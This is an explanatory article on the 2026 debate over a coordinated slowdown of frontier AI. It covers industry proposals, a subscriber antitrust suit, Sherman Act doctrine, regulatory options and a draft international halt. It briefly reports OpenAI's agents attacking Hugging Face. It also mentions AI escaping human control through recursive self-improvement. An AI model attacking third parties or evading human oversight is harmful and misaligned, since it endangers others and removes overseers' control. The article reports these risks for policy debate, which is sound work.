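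## The 2026 dispute over a coordinated slowdown of AI development

In 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies said that AI development should slow down, partly because the technology might escape human control. Courts and governments had to consider whether to let these competitors hold it back.

### How the proposals developed

On June 4, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic disclosed that its model, Claude, now wrote more than 80% of its internal code. It also warned that AI might be close to building its own successors without meaningful human oversight, a process called recursive self-improvement.

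Anthropic wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", where "frontier" means the most capable systems, but it did not announce a pause. It expected to slow down if other leading developers verifiably did the same. The legal scholar Nicholas Felstead sets out Anthropic's conditions in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026). Well-resourced developers in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and check that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic thought that if it stopped alone, another company would take the lead.

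In July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. The first signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that the number of signatories soon rose to 1,224 and that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

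Amodei went further on September 12 in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", pointing to recursive self-improvement and the attack on Hugging Face. He wrote that researchers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his plan. Each company would first let outside evaluators work inside it with the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would later seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

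*AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that the limits could apply to training compute or to the use of AI to improve AI. For example, a model that could break into computers at a certain success rate might have to pass specified safety checks before its developer could continue.

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. But Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

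President Trump rejected the idea. He called the claim that AI would destroy humanity a "HOAX", according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* in Tom's Hardware. China's Global Times said the proposal was an attempt to protect American dominance and shut China out of governing AI, as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

On November 30, Amodei published a second essay, with five principles for legislation. One was a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, to keep people involved in AI development. He also said, in an announcement reproduced in a hostile Hot Air blog post, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment.

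### The subscribers' lawsuit

On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, seeking to represent paying subscribers across the country. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development and that this will make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). No ruling appears to have been reported by early December.

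The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs object to competitors deciding the matter among themselves, but not to the companies asking the government for regulation, or even for an antitrust exemption.

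To win, they must prove there was an agreement, because a company that slows down on its own does not break this law. They trace the coordination to the July letter and the statements of September 12. The lawyer Evan Miller (2026) writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Amodei's rivals endorsed "variations within hours".

A ruling in another case may help them. In August 2026, a federal judge in Massachusetts let students proceed with a claim that 32 colleges had agreed not to compete for applicants whom another college had already admitted. The judge treated a joint statement by some of the colleges as direct evidence of an agreement, according to the National Law Review's *Federal Court Allows Antitrust Class Action Challenging Early Decision Practices to Proceed*. But that statement committed colleges to a particular practice, while "Dario is right" does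 not commit Musk to anything. Altman's specific promise was to admit evaluators, which OpenAI could do without slowing down. The judge also decided only that the students' claim was plausible enough to continue.

Even a weak case can be expensive, because antitrust plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses. If 10 million subscribers paid $240 a year and a court found that a slowdown made the service 10% less valuable, their losses would be $240 million a year. The companies would owe them $720 million for each year of the slowdown.

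### Why a safety agreement looks like a cartel

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing how much an agreement harms competition against how much it helps competition. But they treat some kinds of agreement, usually including those to limit output, as illegal in themselves (*per se*), whatever the reason for them. Felstead warns that a court could see a coordinated pause the same way, since competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

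AI developers who want to slow down also face the same economic problem as members of a price-fixing cartel. Every cartel member gains if all of them produce less, but each can gain more by cheating. Similarly, each AI developer would attract customers by continuing while the others slowed down, so all may continue even if all would prefer a slower pace. Antitrust law deliberately makes it hard for companies to solve this problem, because customers usually benefit when a cartel fails. If AI might kill everyone, customers could instead benefit from an agreement to slow down.

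A court might not let the companies make that argument. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended a ban on competitive bidding by saying that price competition would lower the quality of engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public, and the engineers could not ask a court to decide otherwise for their industry.

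AI companies can still argue that an agreement helps competition. A shared test, for example, might let customers compare the safety of different models. But under this ruling they can't defend a slowdown by showing that Δp × L is greater than C, even with good evidence. The subscribers rely on the same principle. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes them as saying that the law does not let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous".

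Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient in the case of AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who are not party to any transaction. But few companies would want to spend years in court testing that argument.

The legal risk of a pause depends on how companies arrange it. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a safety test pauses work on it, and other developers pause work on similar models until someone fixes the problem. The risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to pause, and high if the companies sign a formal agreement. Separate contracts with the same auditor would be easier to defend than a formal agreement, but one company's failed test would still reduce another's output.

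Commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating would make a pause more likely to work, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that competitors had agreed to limit output. A looser arrangement would be legally safer but would probably reduce the risk of extinction less.

### What the government could permit

Amodei asked the government to mediate talks between companies or issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin. But Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* says AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown, which would go much further than permission to talk.

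The Department of Justice can issue a business review letter, which tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan they have described. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the other federal antitrust agency, can give a similar advisory opinion. These reviews would suit a specific project, such as a joint test for whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. They would not stop subscribers or state governments from suing.

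Guidance covers a whole category of conduct. In 2014, the two agencies said that companies could usually share technical information about cyberattacks without breaking antitrust law. According to Mondaq, a legal news site, similar guidance could cover sharing information about weaknesses in AI models and methods of defence. It would be harder to extend to release dates, investment in training or the pace of development, because companies normally compete over these. Courts may find guidance persuasive, but it does not bind them.

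Only Congress can create a new exemption, which could protect an agreement on the pace of development from private lawsuits as well as from the agencies. An existing law that encourages joint research gives only partial protection, according to Holland & Knight.

Congress could also order developers to stop when their systems reached specified capabilities. The companies would then not need an agreement with one another, and Felstead points out that obeying a law is not a conspiracy. He considers legislation the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

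Current and former antitrust officials have been unenthusiastic about an exemption. Mondaq quotes the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, as saying "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that established companies would use both to keep competitors out. His predecessor, Lina Khan, said existing laws could deal with dangerous or defective products. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet with any leading AI developer that had a concern. Jonathan Kanter, who previously ran the division, said the law did not prohibit legitimate safety work, so companies did not need an exemption for it.

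Kanter's answer is convincing about sharing security information but doesn't settle whether companies may agree to slow down. Khan's answer works for many products because the threat of lawsuits from people who are harmed makes companies careful, but it is weaker for extinction, which would leave no one to sue.

In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published the views of antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026). Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption but thought guidance would be useful. One warned that industries had long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards, as steel companies did when they blocked plastic pipes. Another said that neither agencies nor courts should weigh lost competition against safety, partly because of the *Professional Engineers* ruling. A third opposed an exemption but wanted the government to regulate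 AI in advance, arguing that developers had shown they would not protect the public on their own.

### Four measures compared

The table compares an agreement among companies with other ways to slow AI down or make it safer: mandatory testing, existing state and European rules, and an international halt. The costs are illustrative, and the break-even figures assume a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million and exclude delays in medical progress.

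| Measure | Claimed effect on risk | Possible cost per American | Break-even risk reduction | Enforcement | Effect on competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among companies | A large reduction if it gains a year or two | $2,550 over two years | 0.03 points | Outside evaluators, but companies can leave | Directly reduces competition on capability |
| Mandatory testing | Keeps models that fail off the market | $30 over ten years | 0.0003 points | Government can block a model | Burdens smaller developers unless the law exempts them |
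| State and EU rules | Mainly earlier warning of danger | No estimate; probably small | Unknown | Legal duties, often based on developers' own reports | Probably small |
| International halt | Prevents superintelligence while it holds | $179,000 over twenty years | 1.8 points | Inspections, sanctions and, if necessary, disruption | Ends most competition to build more capable general AI |

The table assumes that the company agreement lowers growth by one percentage point a year for two years. Amodei has not quantified the reduction in risk he expects. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) quotes Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization". If the chance of extinction were 10% and a slowdown halved it, the five-point reduction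 would be worth far more than the lost income.

Even a 1% risk of extinction could justify a slowdown that halved it. But if the slowdown also delayed medicine that would have prevented half of all deaths, the reduction in risk needed to justify it would rise by 0.39 percentage points for each year of delay. Halving a 1% risk, a reduction of 0.5 points, would then justify a one-year delay but not a two-year one.

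Nobody can verify in advance that a slowdown of a year or two would halve the risk. Amodei told CBS News that the probability of something bad is very low if developers build AI the right way and very high if they build it the wrong way. This implies that Δp could be large, but does not show that slower development would make developers choose the right way. An agreement would also be hard to enforce, as many New Deal cartels were even with government support.

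### Mandatory tests and existing rules

In June, before he proposed coordination, Amodei asked for legislation in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei). He compared powerful AI to aircraft, which must pass technical tests before they can carry passengers. Under his proposal, models trained with more than a certain amount of compute would have to be tested independently, by licensed private organizations or a government agency, for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk in any of these areas.

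Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*. If five companies each spent at the same rate, the total would be $10 billion over a decade, or about $30 per American, the same amount that Shulman and Thornley propose spending on AI safety. This rough estimate leaves out the cost of delaying or blocking useful models, which could be much larger.

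The main doubt is whether the tests would work. The major developers already test their models before release, as thezvi observes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, so a legal requirement helps only if somebody acts on the results. Testing before release would also come too late for a system that was dangerous inside the company. Amodei's November proposal addresses this by requiring a risk assessment before training or internal use and letting the government block those too.

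Existing rules require less. Anthropic supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that Amodei describes as transparency legislation. Such laws generally require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. New York's takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. None of these laws limits the overall pace of AI progress.

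Disclosure costs little, and Amodei thinks it was the right approach while the dangers were still unclear, but he now says that transparency is not enough. Thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and another that it actually follows, and worries that a company could satisfy reporting rules without changing much.

### The international halt

Scher and his colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as do Yudkowsky and Soares. In November 2025, they published a draft treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition and try to bring in every other country.

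The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations and require official approval for runs above 10²². This limit is strict, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already used about 4 × 10²⁴. People could keep using existing AI systems, and developers could build specialized ones, such as self-driving cars. Owners would have to keep any group of more than 16 advanced chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored facility.

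The draft treaty would also restrict research, which Scher and colleagues admit is normally a bad idea. They cite evidence that better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year and two after two years to provide the same protection. After three years, even a single chip could be too powerful. Inspectors can't watch every computer, so the treaty tries to stop the research that would make small computers dangerous.

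If a country broke the rules, the coalition could start with diplomacy and sanctions, then disrupt the forbidden work by other means. Such enforcement might deter cheating, but if it led to an attack on a nuclear-armed country, the treaty could add to the danger it was meant to reduce.

The researchers argue that a 10% chance of extinction (p) is unacceptable, given how much societies do to prevent far smaller dangers. On Δp, they argue that the treaty would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if countries adopted it today. Even if they are right, some of the risk could return when the halt ended, and they acknowledge that secret projects or countries outside the treaty might defeat it sooner.

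They list lost benefits from AI and costs to industry and financial markets, but give no monetary estimate of them in the main text. If the halt lasted 20 years and lowered annual growth by one percentage point throughout, the total loss would be 210% of a year's GDP, or about $179,000 per American. To justify that loss, the halt would have to lower the risk by 1.8 percentage points, which is 18% of a 10% risk but more than all of a 1% risk.

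A 20-year delay to medicine that prevents half of all deaths would raise the break-even figure by another 7.75 points. The halt would then have to remove almost all of a 10% risk to be worthwhile for people alive today. The treaty's exemption for specialized AI would greatly reduce this loss if those systems could produce most of the new medicines.

Other figures in the debate don't measure lost output either. Axios reports that about 40% of the US stock market depends on expectations about AI. That indicates how much investors might lose, but share prices could fall without an equal fall in output. Gan's model does estimate the value of lost AI services, but its inputs are invented and it describes a far longer interruption than Anthropic's six-week delay in training.

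### Would the largest companies gain?

The most common objection is that the companies asking for restrictions would benefit from them. The American Conservative predicts a cartel that would help Anthropic and other established developers at the expense of newcomers. *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), a technology adviser's opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that Anthropic could afford to comply with complex rules but a ten-person start-up could not.

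Amodei's compute threshold partly addresses this objection, because a ten-person start-up is unlikely to train a model large enough to need testing. It gives less help to a well-funded newcomer that wants to compete with Anthropic, since spending $200 million a year on evaluators would take a much larger share of the newcomer's revenue than of Anthropic's. A government could reduce this burden by paying for the tests or charging companies according to their sales.

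Open-source models are harder to deal with. The Washington Examiner article says tests would force users to buy access from companies like Anthropic. But a developer can't take back a model that people have downloaded if someone later finds a serious danger. A strict test before publication is therefore reasonable for the most powerful open models, even though it helps Anthropic.

Other parts of Amodei's proposal are less convenient for an established company. He opposes a federal law that would prevent states from passing stricter rules, and he says complying with regulations should not protect companies from liability. A company that only wanted protection from competitors and lawsuits would probably have asked for the opposite. Thezvi, who criticizes Amodei for not being cautious enough, agrees with him on both points.

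The choice of evaluators is a more serious concern. Critics say people with personal or financial connections to Anthropic would supervise the industry. Whether or not those connections affect anyone's judgement, a developer should not be able to choose and pay the organization that decides whether its competitors may release a model. A public agency could assign evaluators and collect the fees.

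### If China does not slow down

Amodei calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He wants a slower pace that still keeps the United States ahead. Yet Scher and colleagues estimated that if only the United States stopped, the most advanced Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

The length of the lead limits how much time a one-sided slowdown can gain. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and China continues at its present speed. If the Americans stop completely, they lose their lead after six months. If they continue at half speed, they lose it after a year, by which time they have made six months of progress. In both cases, safety researchers gain only six months, not the year or two that Amodei hopes for.

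He would protect the lead by restricting sales of advanced chips to China and preventing the theft of American models. Critics reply that earlier restrictions encouraged China to build its own chip industry. Views on the size of the lead also differ. Alberto thinks China is too far behind for a slowdown to threaten American dominance, while Axios reports fears that Chinese open models are catching up.

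Even a six-month slowdown would have some use. Researchers could spend the time finding out why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, for example. But if the agreement continued after China had caught up, it would no longer control the most advanced systems. The agreement could then increase the risk if the new leader was less careful, while American users continued to bear the economic losses.

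Chinese participation would remove this limit, but it is hard to invite a country to cooperate while promising to keep it behind. Tom's Hardware reports that China Daily complained of a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". China Daily was objecting to the terms and did not rule out a joint slowdown. MIRI tries to meet such objections in its draft by giving China and the United States equal roles from the start, but the draft would require both to accept inspections and stop work that each considers vital to its power.

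### Who should decide?

Even an agreement that lowered the risk would give a few executives power over a technology that affects everyone. The companies could decide how long to slow down, which dangers to address and when they had done enough. Voters could not replace those executives, and customers would have fewer competing companies to choose from. The plaintiffs call the arrangement a "shortcut" that replaces each company's responsibility with collective restraint.

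The companies can fairly reply that they asked the government to help. The American Conservative quotes Amodei as saying in September that regulation would be the most effective way to slow AI, because it would also cover developers that refused to cooperate. The plaintiffs also accept regulation. The strongest objections to a private agreement therefore don't apply to a law that sets limits in public and lets courts review how officials enforce them.

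Such a law would still have to pass. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and want structured safety talks until Washington has better leadership. In the meantime, each company can lawfully slow its own work and admit evaluators. But thezvi says evaluators have not received all the access Anthropic and OpenAI promised, partly because the companies want to protect their trade secrets. A law could give evaluators a right to that access and require them to report serious dangers to the government as well as to the company.
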